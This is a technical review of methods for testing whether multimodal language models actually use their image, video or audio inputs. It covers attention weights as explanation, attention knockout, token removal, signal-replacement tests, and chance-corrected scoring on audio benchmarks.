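In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that attention weights faithfully explain a prediction only if they agree with other measures of each word's importance and if different weights would lead to different predictions. To test the first requirement, they compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion, where 1 means perfect agreement.

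"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether changing the attention weights in a trained model changes its prediction. In one negative review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste". Replacing the weights with ones constructed to highlight "was" left the model's output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument based on replacing the weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review, without training any model that would produce them. With 179 words in an average review and a single number as output, many sets of weights will give the same result, so their existence does not show that the weights the model computed were meaningless.

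Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention by retraining the model with all words weighted equally. On one set of news articles, its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Replacing the attention weights in a model that barely needs them provides little evidence about attention in general. For detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention contributed more there.

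They then gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, the classifier scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from another model, which they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The pattern was similar for film reviews, although on one of the four tasks the alternative weights worked just as well. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered that a different model could use.

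Learned attention weights are not arbitrary, but a high weight does not show that a token caused the output. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that this may be partly because the encoder mixes information from different words at each position. When they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.65. A multimodal backbone mixes positions across dozens of layers, so the problem is likely to be worse than in the 2019 models.

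### Attention compared with causal effect

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues tested whether attention identifies the parts of a model that matter. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and kept 200 photographs that the models identified correctly. To disable a head's access to the image, they replaced the image's keys and values at that head with averages.

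Disabling one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score in 80% of cases, probably because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore disabled many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear model:

predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and each θ estimates that head's contribution. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was at least 0.88 in every model.

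The heads' estimated contributions did not correlate significantly with their attention to the image. Early heads in the LLaVA models attended strongly to the image but contributed little, and the important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. The usual remedy for averaging, which is to choose the heads with the most image attention, can therefore select the wrong ones.

Attention was more useful for ranking image tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure in LLaVA models, disabling combinations of image tokens instead of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's estimated contribution correlated with its attention at 0.70, so attention accounted for about half of the variation. Tokens that contributed a lot usually had high attention, but so did many that contributed little. Only some of the patches showing the object mattered, along with a few in the background.

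The task was simple, and the test included only photographs the models had already got right. The correlation may be lower for questions that require reasoning or for images the models get wrong.

Attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a text-only model that had been told not to use a particular word. When the model used the word anyway, 1.1% of its attention at that step went to the word's mention in the instruction, compared with 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. Something other than the amount of attention therefore determined whether the model followed the instruction.

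### Does high text dominance mean the image goes unused?

Wu and colleagues tested whether models attend less to images when the images matter less. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions by LLaVA-1.5-7B's MDI, divided them into five equal groups, and compared accuracy with and without the image.

| Group | MDI | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest MDI | 0.7–1.8 | 15% | 20% |
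| Highest MDI | 6.0–15.6 | 30% | 10% |

Across the five groups, having the image generally helped more as MDI increased. Wu and colleagues call this a misallocation, because the model gave image tokens relatively little attention on the questions where the image mattered most.

A flaw in MDI explains the same numbers better than misallocated attention does. If removing the image lowers accuracy by 20 points, then at least a fifth of the answers in that group depended on the image. The model made the most measurable use of the image in the group where MDI suggested it used the image least. To show misallocation, Wu and colleagues would have to raise attention to the image on these questions and find that accuracy improved, but this experiment left attention unchanged.

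The paper's case study conflicts with the group results. In it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered one biology question correctly with an MDI of 2.3 and another incorrectly with an MDI of 7.1. The paper suggests that high text dominance led the model to rely on prior knowledge. In the larger test, with LLaVA, accuracy with the image was twice as high in the group with the highest MDI as in the group with the lowest.

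Question length could also produce the pattern. If a model gives half its attention to the text and half to 576 image tokens, a question of 30 tokens has an MDI of 19.2 and one of 120 tokens has an MDI of 4.8. Short questions, such as "What does this diagram show?", may also depend more on the image, because they contain less information. MDI and the benefit of the image would then rise together even if the model always divided its attention the same way. Comparing questions of similar length would test this.

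Neither reading is well supported, because the sample seems to be small. All the accuracies printed for this test are multiples of 5%, which is what groups of 20 questions would produce. If so, the 20-point loss is four questions and the 5-point gain is one. Even if only four answers changed, all from right to wrong, changes that were equally likely in either direction would all go the same way one time in eight. The highest group also ends at an MDI of 15.6, below the 15.63 that the paper gives as the model's average for its last layers, so the sorting must have used other layers or other questions.

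Net accuracy can also understate how much a model uses the image. In the group with the lowest MDI, the image may have corrected some answers and made others wrong. Counting the individual answers that changed would show this.

### Uses for attention maps

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges great care in interpreting attention but notes that it can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input. Such a diagnosis is a hypothesis to test, and it works best when researchers compare the same model on similar prompts, because differences in length and attention sinks then matter less. Fazli and colleagues, for example, found that when InstructBLIP named objects that were not in the picture, the image had less relevance to those words than to correct ones. But the false words also tended to come later in the description, and the image's relevance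 declined as the text grew longer, so position could explain some of the difference.

Attention is also useful for choosing which image tokens to keep. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens on MMMU-Pro. Accuracy was 33.4% when they kept the tokens that received the most attention inside the backbone, 30.3% when they kept a random selection, and 33.2% with the full image. Ranking by attention was clearly better than chance, but MMMU-Pro is not a very demanding test, since removing a random 90% of the image tokens lowers accuracy by only about three points.

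With the sinks removed, a map can also show where the relevant object is. Zhang and colleagues used attention maps to choose which part of a photograph to enlarge when a model became uncertain. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned map. The raw map also contained the object's location, but the sinks had higher weights. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, enlarging the crop raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw maps and 4.1 with the cleaned ones.

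Researchers can tell from an attention weight whether information passed directly from one token to another only if the weight is exactly zero, and they have to use the mask to make it zero.

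## Blocking attention to trace where the signal goes

Attention knockout sets the attention weights between chosen tokens to zero while a model runs, so that information can't pass directly between them. Researchers then check how the output changes. Geva and colleagues developed the technique to study how text-only language models recall facts. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) extended it to questions about images.

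### Setting up a knockout

The researcher adds a second mask to the attention formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M + M′) V

M is the usual causal mask. M′ is minus infinity where a target token would attend to a source token, and zero elsewhere. Source tokens, such as image patches, hold the information, and target tokens, such as the words of the question, would receive it. The blocked attention goes to the remaining tokens. If an answer token placed 10% of its attention on the image, 30% on the question and 60% on an attention sink, blocking the image would raise the question's share to 33% and the sink's to 67%.

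Researchers also choose which layers to block. Blocking from layer *l* onwards tests whether the transfer is complete by then, while blocking a few layers around *l* tests whether it happens there. Blocking a single layer is usually not enough. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which examines models that control robots, blocks a window of layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the hidden state that each layer passes to the next. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) blocks three layers at a time and reports similar results with other window sizes.

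The choice of target tokens matters just as much. If only the token being generated loses access to the image, it can still get image information from the question or from earlier words of the answer. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, call this method "lazy blocking". Their "total blocking" stops every token after the image from attending to it.

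For short answers, Zhang and colleagues measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer, which can reveal effects too small to change the answer. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly. Other researchers report the drop in accuracy. For longer outputs, researchers need a way to compare two passages of free text.

### Query tokens as a store of image information

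Kaduri and colleagues applied knockout to InternVL2-76B, a large open image model, using 80 random photographs and the prompt "describe the image". The prompt tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention from the words of the description. This was surprising because the prompt contained no information about any of the photographs.

For each blocked run, GPT-4 listed the physical objects in the original description and the new one and matched the two lists, which gave an F1 score. In one case the original mentioned pigeons, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the blocked model mentioned only a pigeon, so precision was 1, recall was one third and F1 was 0.5. In a check of 316 objects from 20 images, GPT-4 matched human raters' judgments 95.7% of the time. The highest F1 score achievable in practice was about 0.8 rather than 1, because GPT-4 did not always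 identify the same objects in nearly equivalent descriptions.

| Blocked attention | Layers | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to image | all | 0.4 |
| Query to image | all | 0 |
| Answer to image, query to image, or both | all except 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

When the answer tokens couldn't attend to the image, the model could get image information only through the query tokens. It still named the main objects and scored about half the ceiling, but it lost some details and invented others. It described a marine's white cap as black and left out the smartphone. The hidden states of the words "describe the image" therefore held a rough summary of the photograph, and some of the attention to those words was attention to stored image information. An index that counts all of that attention as attention to text, as the MDI does, can't detect this.

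We don't know how much of the 60% went to stored image information. Kaduri and colleagues divided all tokens into image, query and generated text, with no separate group for the system prompt, so attention to a sink near the start would probably count as attention to the query.

A further experiment gives some idea of what the summary contained. Kaduri and colleagues kept the hidden states from "describe the image" and asked the model yes-or-no questions about the picture, where guessing would score 50%. With the query tokens alone, the model scored 73.5% on the type of scene and 70% on the identity of celebrities, but only 46.7% each on counting and colour. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 81.5%, compared with 84.8% for the full image.

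The zero in the table is harder to interpret. When the query tokens could not attend to the image, the answer tokens still could, yet the model apologised and wrote that it was unable to describe images, as if it had received none. The model may describe an image only if the query tokens carry information that one is present, so the zero does not prove that answer tokens can't read objects directly from image tokens. The rise from 0.4 to about 0.8 when the answer tokens regained access to the image in layers 20 to 40 suggests that they do read objects directly.

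These results come from one generic prompt and few images, and the score counts objects but not their attributes or positions. With a more specific question, the query tokens might store quite different information. However, Kaduri and colleagues found the same pattern in the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### The layers where information moves

In InternVL2-76B, the description's attention to the image was highest in the first few layers, dropped sharply, and rose moderately between layers 20 and 40. Yet the model produced a nearly complete description when it had access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the total. The layers with the most attention to the image were therefore not the most important. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important layers were 4 to 20, about half of the model.

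Zhang and colleagues traced a more detailed sequence in four LLaVA models, using six types of question about real photographs. General information about the whole image reached the question's tokens in the lower layers. Information about the objects mentioned in the question followed in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the combined information moved from the question's tokens to the last position, where the model predicts its answer.

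Which layers matter most depends on the model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking attention to an object's patches did the most damage in the early to middle layers of LLaVA models, but in the middle to later layers of InternVL. Blocking it in several neighbouring layers at once had a larger effect, so the models seem to gather information about an object over many layers.

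Video adds a step because the model has to relate frames to one another. In *Map the Flow* (2025), video tokens exchange information across frames in the early to middle layers, and the result then moves to words in the question that refer to time. *Before It Fades* (2026) blocked the last token's attention one layer at a time. The effect on questions about the order or timing of events peaked at certain layers, and the information faded in later ones.

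*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on clips with sound and pictures. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the sound and pictures in the middle layers caused large drops, while blocking the last token from attending to them caused almost none. The paper concludes that information from sound and pictures reaches the answer through the question tokens. The second result alone is weak evidence for this, because a model may use another route when one is blocked.

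### Models can switch routes

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested for such switching by comparing knockout with patching, which replaces some hidden states with those from a different run. Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, and its mirror image shows the cup on the right. The researchers run the model on the original but replace the hidden states of the question's tokens with those from a run on the mirror image. The image tokens now indicate "left" and the question's tokens "right", so the model's answer shows which group it relied on.

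Their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural photographs show how far the two methods can disagree:

| | Naming an object | Relation between two objects | Position of one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with image | 97.9% | 85.1% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy without image | 9.6% | 26.4% | 22.7% |
| Change when the last token can't attend to the image | +1.4 | −1.5 | +3.6 |
| Change when the question can't attend to the image | −2.7 | −34.9 | −18.3 |
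| Patched answers that followed the question's tokens | 3.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |

For questions about relations and positions, both methods indicate that the information passes through the question. For naming objects, patching shows that the last token normally reads the answer straight from the image tokens, which it followed in 96.7% of cases. Yet neither block, including the one on this direct route, lowered the score by more than three points, whereas removing the image lowered it by 88. A researcher who ran only the two blocking tests might wrongly conclude that the image hardly mattered.

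The question's tokens also carried enough information to identify the object, though the model did not normally use it. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with random noise but gave the question's tokens their hidden states from the real photograph, the model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly.

Salazar and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether images reach the answer directly or through the question. The route also depended on the prompt. When it listed the possible answers, the question's tokens began to influence object naming too. Their knockouts did not block the special tokens in the prompt, so image information may have passed through those.

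### When the answer needs the image

A model that writes a long answer may need the image at some words and not at others. Gupta and colleagues gave four models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked for both answers in fixed sentences. They then applied total blocking at different words:

| Model | No block | During "The fruit in the image is" | At the fruit's name |
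|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8% | 65.5% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 69.5% | 28.5% |

Blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 27 to 50 points at the fruit's name but did not lower it during the answer's introductory words. Averaging over the whole answer would hide this difference.

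The remaining accuracy does not mean that image information leaked through. LLaVA-OneVision-7B named a banana for about 62% of the photographs, although only 8% showed one, so it got nearly 70% of the banana photographs right by default. Other models denied that there was a fruit or borrowed a noun from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". The Qwen models sometimes denied that the photograph showed the correct fruit and then named it, as in "not oranges, its a close-up of oranges", and the scoring counted these answers as correct.

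Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count coloured shapes. When the model answered immediately, blocking attention from the answer to the image did not lower accuracy, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. When it reasoned step by step, the same block lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on a set of 50 images. The loss was about a third smaller if the block began after 32 tokens of reasoning, and small if it began after 64. Counting objects in real photographs showed a similar difference between immediate answers and step-by-step reasoning.

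The model depended less on the image once the necessary facts were in the text. In a harder version of the task, the model had to count the objects of one colour in one quarter of the picture. Blocking attention to the image before the model had written the colours reduced accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no measurable effect. Supplying the colours in the prompt also removed the loss, while adding text of the same length without the colours did not.

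The model also stored image information outside the text it had written. Osaka and colleagues had the model continue from a fixed 64-token passage and blocked attention to the image from that point on. With a passage from a normal run, blocking the image lowered the score by 6 points if the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image and by 14 points if they had not. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the hidden states, though the experiment can't identify which ones.

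### Removing image tokens partway through

Researchers can also delete image tokens after a given layer. This is a stronger intervention than blocking text from attending to them, because the remaining image tokens lose access to them as well. Chen and colleagues' results for FastV show how much of the image a model still needs after the first two layers. The method ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive and removes the lowest. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, removal after layer 2 gave these scores:

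| Image tokens removed | Nocaps (captions) | Flickr30k (captions) | A-OKVQA (questions) | MMMU (exam questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |

Removing half the image tokens made almost no difference. In a retrained version of the model, removing a random half was nearly as harmless as removing the half that received the least attention, which suggests that neighbouring patches contain much of the same information. The average score hides a difference between tasks when 90% of the tokens were removed. The caption scores each fell by more than 24 points, while the exam score did not fall at all, much as Wu and colleagues found on MMMU-Pro.

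FastV always keeps some image tokens. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all of them after a chosen layer in LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models. Accuracy on single-token multiple-choice answers held up fairly well when the tokens were removed early. Captions got sharply worse, and approached their original quality only when the image tokens were kept until the later layers. Both tasks used the same images, so the difference came from the kind of output. But guessing limits how far multiple-choice accuracy can fall, which makes these answers look somewhat more robust than they are.

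When the image tokens were removed early, models that answered directly were right more often than models that reasoned step by step first. This agrees with Osaka and colleagues' finding that an immediate answer can rely on image information already passed to the question tokens, while a longer answer draws on the image again.

If a model gives the same answer after losing its image tokens at layer 15, it no longer needed them after that layer. It may still have used them heavily in earlier layers, which can transfer the relevant content to the question's tokens. To show that a model never used the image, researchers must remove or replace it before the first layer. If removing the image tokens at layer 5 harms performance more than removing them at layer 15, some computation in the layers between depended on them.

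Ghosh and colleagues replaced image tokens in later layers with their versions from earlier layers, and the captions kept nearly the same meaning. Most of the later processing of those tokens was therefore unnecessary for captions, although the model still had to read the tokens, since removing them did harm.

### Damage and interference

A drop in accuracy can also overstate how much information a connection carries. Ordinary training doesn't include blocked attention or missing tokens, so the intervention may put the model's hidden states into a condition it can't handle. When Chen and colleagues removed the first half of the system prompt's tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on Nocaps fell from 100.3 to 17.5, and it stopped producing valid answers to the exam questions. Those tokens come before the image, so they can't contain any information about it. The model probably failed because it had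 been using them as attention sinks.

Partial blocking can lower accuracy more than complete blocking. In Gupta and colleagues' smallest model, accuracy on the fruit was 31.1% when every later token lost access to the image, but 6.4% when only the current token did. The second condition removed less information, so loss of information can't explain the lower score.

Some of the damage from removing image tokens occurs because the model has not adapted to their absence. Ghosh and colleagues trained models with image tokens removed to reproduce the original models' outputs. Caption quality recovered substantially for removal at most depths, and almost fully for removal in late layers. Exact answers about charts recovered much less, which suggests that early removal had destroyed details they required.

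Blocking attention can also improve an answer. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that when sound and picture conflicted, blocking attention from the generated words to the video, especially in deeper layers, improved the model's understanding of the audio. The video had been making the output worse, so a rise in accuracy is evidence of causal use, just as a fall is.

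Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance stayed stable when they blocked text from attending to the 90% of image tokens with the least attention. Blocking the top 10% cut its score on reading text in photographs by more than half. They also tried several masks for each image and counted the model as correct if any mask produced the right answer. Accuracy on one set of questions about real-world scenes rose from 55.6% to 61.6%, but this overstates the benefit of masking, since several attempts give the model more chances to be right by luck.

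Changing the content of the image tokens avoids much of the ambiguity, because it leaves every connection open. Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values of the image with those from a version in which some shapes were recoloured, changing the correct count. The model's answers moved towards the new count only if the swap came before it had written down the colours. Recolouring a shape outside the relevant quarter caused no clear loss of accuracy, so the swap itself did not seem to disrupt the model.

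## Removing or replacing the signal: how to set up and score the test

A simpler test, which also works on closed models, is to remove or replace the signal, ask the same question and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with images, EEG and other signals. Audio is a good example because different teams have tried most kinds of replacement, often on the same models and benchmarks.

### Setting up the test

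1. Run the model on every question with the original signal, and save each answer as well as the overall accuracy.
2. Repeat this run with identical settings to find out how often answers change by themselves.
3. Replace the signal and run the model again, keeping the question, answer options, prompt and sampling settings the same.
4. Compare the accuracies, then compare the answers item by item.

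A repeat run with the original input is easy to skip, but it can change a surprising number of answers. *Where You Put It Matters* (2026) sent Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3.5 identical prompts about recordings twice. On 6.8% to 16.2% of items, one answer was right and the other wrong. If a tenth of the answers change after the input is replaced, the replacement may have had no effect.

The choice of replacement matters too:

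| Change | What it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the signal | What the model can answer from text | The input is unfamiliar, and the model may refuse |
| Silence or a blank image | The signal's content, with its place in the input still filled | The blank can disturb answers or count as evidence ("no dog is barking") |
| Noise | The same, with a signal that isn't empty | Loud noise can disrupt the model, and some noise resembles rain or static |
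| Another example's signal | Whether this signal in particular matters | The new signal may support the same answer, or a wrong one |
| The same signal in a different order | Order and timing | The question may not depend on order |

### Deletion, silence and noise

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, object that deleting a signal changes the task, so a drop in accuracy reflects both reliance on the signal and the effect of unfamiliar input. They instead kept all the inputs and damaged parts of them, using 273 questions that came with text, sound and pictures. At the strongest setting, removing part of the sound lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to 78.9%, while distorting the sound raised it slightly to 86.2%. Damaged audio is also unfamiliar, so this approach only reduces the problem. The pictures may also have made up for some of the missing sound.

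Li, Lin and Lee (2025) found in *When Silence Matters* that silence changes models' answers even when the task has nothing to do with sound, so it isn't a neutral replacement. They added five seconds of silence to written arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy stayed at 79.15%, but 10.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On science questions, Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.3%, and 15.7% of its answers changed in this way. Both models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Longer silences and louder noise had larger effects.

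Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, therefore deleted the audio altogether, while He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, had replaced it with 30 seconds of silence. Both teams tested two of the same models on MMAU and MMAR, which are sets of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds:

| Accuracy | MMAU, deleted | MMAU, silent | MMAR, deleted | MMAR, silent |
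|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 38.3% | 38.8% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.7% | 48.5% | 41.3% | 32.4% |

The two methods agree almost exactly on MMAU but differ by seven to nine points on MMAR, in opposite directions for the two models. The teams also scored answers differently, so the use of silence may not explain the whole gap, but a difference of a few points between papers means little.

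### Swapping signals between examples

In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) proposed replacing each question's signal with one from a randomly chosen example in the test set. The model still receives a natural signal, but one with no particular connection to the question. They repeated this five times per question and subtracted the average accuracy with swapped signals from the original accuracy. The difference can be divided by the original accuracy to compare models on the same task, or by the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to compare results across tasks.

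Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mizar*, compared swapping with silence in two very small audio models, taking each replacement from the same domain as the original recording:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Silence | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar, MMAU | 52.9% | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| Mizar, MMAR | 42.4% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Mellow, MMAU | 41.5% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| Mellow, MMAR | 35.6% | 33.6% | 32.1% |

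Accuracy was nearly the same with silence as with an unrelated recording, so the drop under silence is unlikely to have been mostly a reaction to silence itself. With an unrelated recording, Mizar still scored well above chance (about 25%) on MMAU. Both models have fewer than 170 million parameters, and the two replacements may not give such similar results in larger models.

Swapping can badly understate a model's dependence on the signal if one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 90 of 100 ECGs are regular and a model reads every one correctly. After a random swap, about 81% of pairs match a regular trace with a "regular" label (0.9 × 0.9), and 1% match an irregular trace with an "irregular" label. The model still scores about 82%, even though every answer comes from the ECG.

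*SHAPE* (2022) recommends separating swaps between examples with the same correct answer from swaps between examples with different correct answers, because their effects can cancel out. In the ECG case, the model would score 100% on the same-answer swaps and 0% on the others, which would make its dependence on the signal obvious.

### Reordering one signal

Cutting a recording into pieces and shuffling them keeps most of its sounds but destroys their order. In *Heard But Not Said*, Shin (2026) asked models when a described moment, such as the guitar dropping out, occurred in a piece of music, then shuffled the track in two-second pieces and asked again. Four models gave the same answer as before for most tracks. Most models returned a fixed time span that depended on how the question was phrased.

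In two Qwen models, attention was higher at the described moment and moved with it to its new position after the shuffle, but the times these models gave were no better than the best constant guess.

The test worked because the question was about timing. The shuffle would not have changed the correct answer to a question about which instruments play on the track.

A stricter version reorders the signal so that the correct answer changes. *Don't CLAP* (2026) used pairs of recordings in which two instruments started in opposite orders, with a caption for each. Each caption was right for one recording and wrong for the other, so a model that preferred one caption because of its wording would score exactly 50%. The models scored between 49.7% and 53.8%, so they hardly used the order of the instruments.

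### Two baselines from other models

Running the original text backbone on the questions measures how well it could answer them before any audio training. Foo and colleagues found that the backbones of eight audio models averaged 37.4% on MMAU, while the audio models themselves averaged 44.6% without audio. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B share a backbone that scored 45.5%. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 48.7% and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9%. Audio training apparently made Audio Flamingo 3 much better at answering such questions without audio. Testing only the backbone would not detect this improvement, which may come from learning which answers are common.

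To capture those patterns, researchers can train a model on the benchmark's questions and answers without the signal. This baseline comes from research on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers trained only on the second sentence did better than chance, which showed that the way people had written the examples contained clues to the answers. In audio, *Omni-R1* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on text alone strongly improved its answers to questions about audio. A higher score on an audio benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at using audio, even if it was already using its audio input.

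Text-only scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that text-only models often declined to answer questions about music they couldn't hear until the prompt required them to guess. If refusals count as wrong answers, a benchmark will seem to require the signal more than it does.

This may have happened in *MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark of 5,305 questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 16.3% on it from text alone, below the 23.4% expected from guessing. Kumar and colleagues take the low text-only scores as evidence that the benchmark can't be solved without audio. But Foo and colleagues got 31.2% from the same model on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, so the low figure is more likely due to refusals or the scoring method than to a lack of clues in the text.

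### The retained fraction and chance

The simplest summary of a removal test is the retained fraction, which is accuracy without the signal divided by accuracy with it. Foo and colleagues calculated it for eight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The average was 65% on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72% on the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro. *GlobeAudio* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-Omni-Flash on questions in many languages. Without audio, the model's accuracy fell by 24.9 points to 47.2%, or about 65% of the original.

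These figures exaggerate how much the models can do without audio, because guessing alone earns 25% on four-option questions. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing k without the signal by k with it gives a corrected retained fraction:

(accuracy without signal − c) / (accuracy with signal − c)

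Applied to the results of Foo and colleagues, the correction changes the picture considerably:

| | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Retained | Retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, average | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR, average | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25% | 60.5% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro, average | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0% | 60.9% | 25% | 81% | 72% |
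| DeSTA-2.5, MMAU | 65.2% | 28.1% | 25% | 43% | 8% |

Without audio, DeSTA-2.5 barely beats guessing on MMAU, although the raw fraction suggests that it can do nearly half the benchmark. Its lead over chance is about as large as the margin of error, which is almost three points either way with 1,000 questions. MMAU-Pro retains the most by the raw measure, but MMAU retains slightly more after the correction, because MMAU-Pro's lower accuracy with audio had inflated its raw fraction.

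The correction requires the right chance level. Foo and colleagues used 25% for MMAR, but He and colleagues give 29.3%. Using 29.3% lowers the corrected fraction from 29% to 18%. The ratio also becomes unreliable when a model scores close to chance even with the signal, because the denominator is then small.

Ignoring chance can distort other comparisons. Kumar and colleagues gave Audio Flamingo 3 the same 177 questions with three options and with ten. Its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 37.8%, which they took as evidence that more options make the questions harder. But chance accuracy fell from 33.3% to 10%, and by the formula above, the fraction of questions the model answered without guessing rose slightly, from 27% to 31%.

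Kumar and colleagues also replaced MMAU-Pro's recordings with random noise:

| Model | Original audio | Noise | Retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 47.2% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 38.7% | 34.9% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1% | 31.3% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2% | 30.6% | 25% |

The last column is approximate because the averages include open-ended questions, which have no clear chance level. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models use the audio and that the wording of the questions contains few clues. The Qwen results fit this conclusion fairly well, but Audio Flamingo 3's result does not, since it scored twice the chance level when given only noise. The questions must contain clues available to every model, but the models clearly differ in how well they use them.

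A benchmark average also combines very different kinds of question. On MMAU-Pro, Foo and colleagues found that removing the audio lowered the average score from 57.6% to 33.0% on speech but only from 44.5% to 41.6% on other sounds. Removing the audio raised the score on open-ended questions from 66.0% to 67.9%. They suggest that audio can distract models when the text already points to an answer. Another language model graded the open-ended answers, and it may also have scored plausible guesses too highly.

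### Sorting the questions

Foo and colleagues then sorted each model's questions by whether it answered correctly with and without audio. The averages for MMAU imply this split:

| | Right without audio | Wrong without audio |
|---|---|---|
| Right with audio | 39.5% | 29.1% |
| Wrong with audio | 5.1% | 26.3% |

They call the upper left group "text-solvable" and the upper right group "audio-needed". These labels are only approximate for individual questions, because a model that guessed at random among four options each time would be right with audio and wrong without it on 19% of questions.

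Using several models makes the sorting more reliable. In a study by He and colleagues, three models answered 571,000 training questions with silent audio. A question was classed as weakly dependent on audio if at least two of the three models answered it correctly. By this measure, 54.8% of the questions were weakly dependent, compared with the 16% expected if the models had guessed independently. The share was 75.5% for one source of questions about reasoning and 26.7% for questions about timing. Another language model judged that about a third of the weakly dependent questions could be answered from clues in their wording and the rest from general knowledge.

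### How much of a recording a model needs

Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two to five equal parts and asked the question about each part separately. Only 3.0% to 4.2% of the audio-needed questions could not be answered from any single part. They conclude that the benchmarks rarely require a model to combine information from different parts of a recording.

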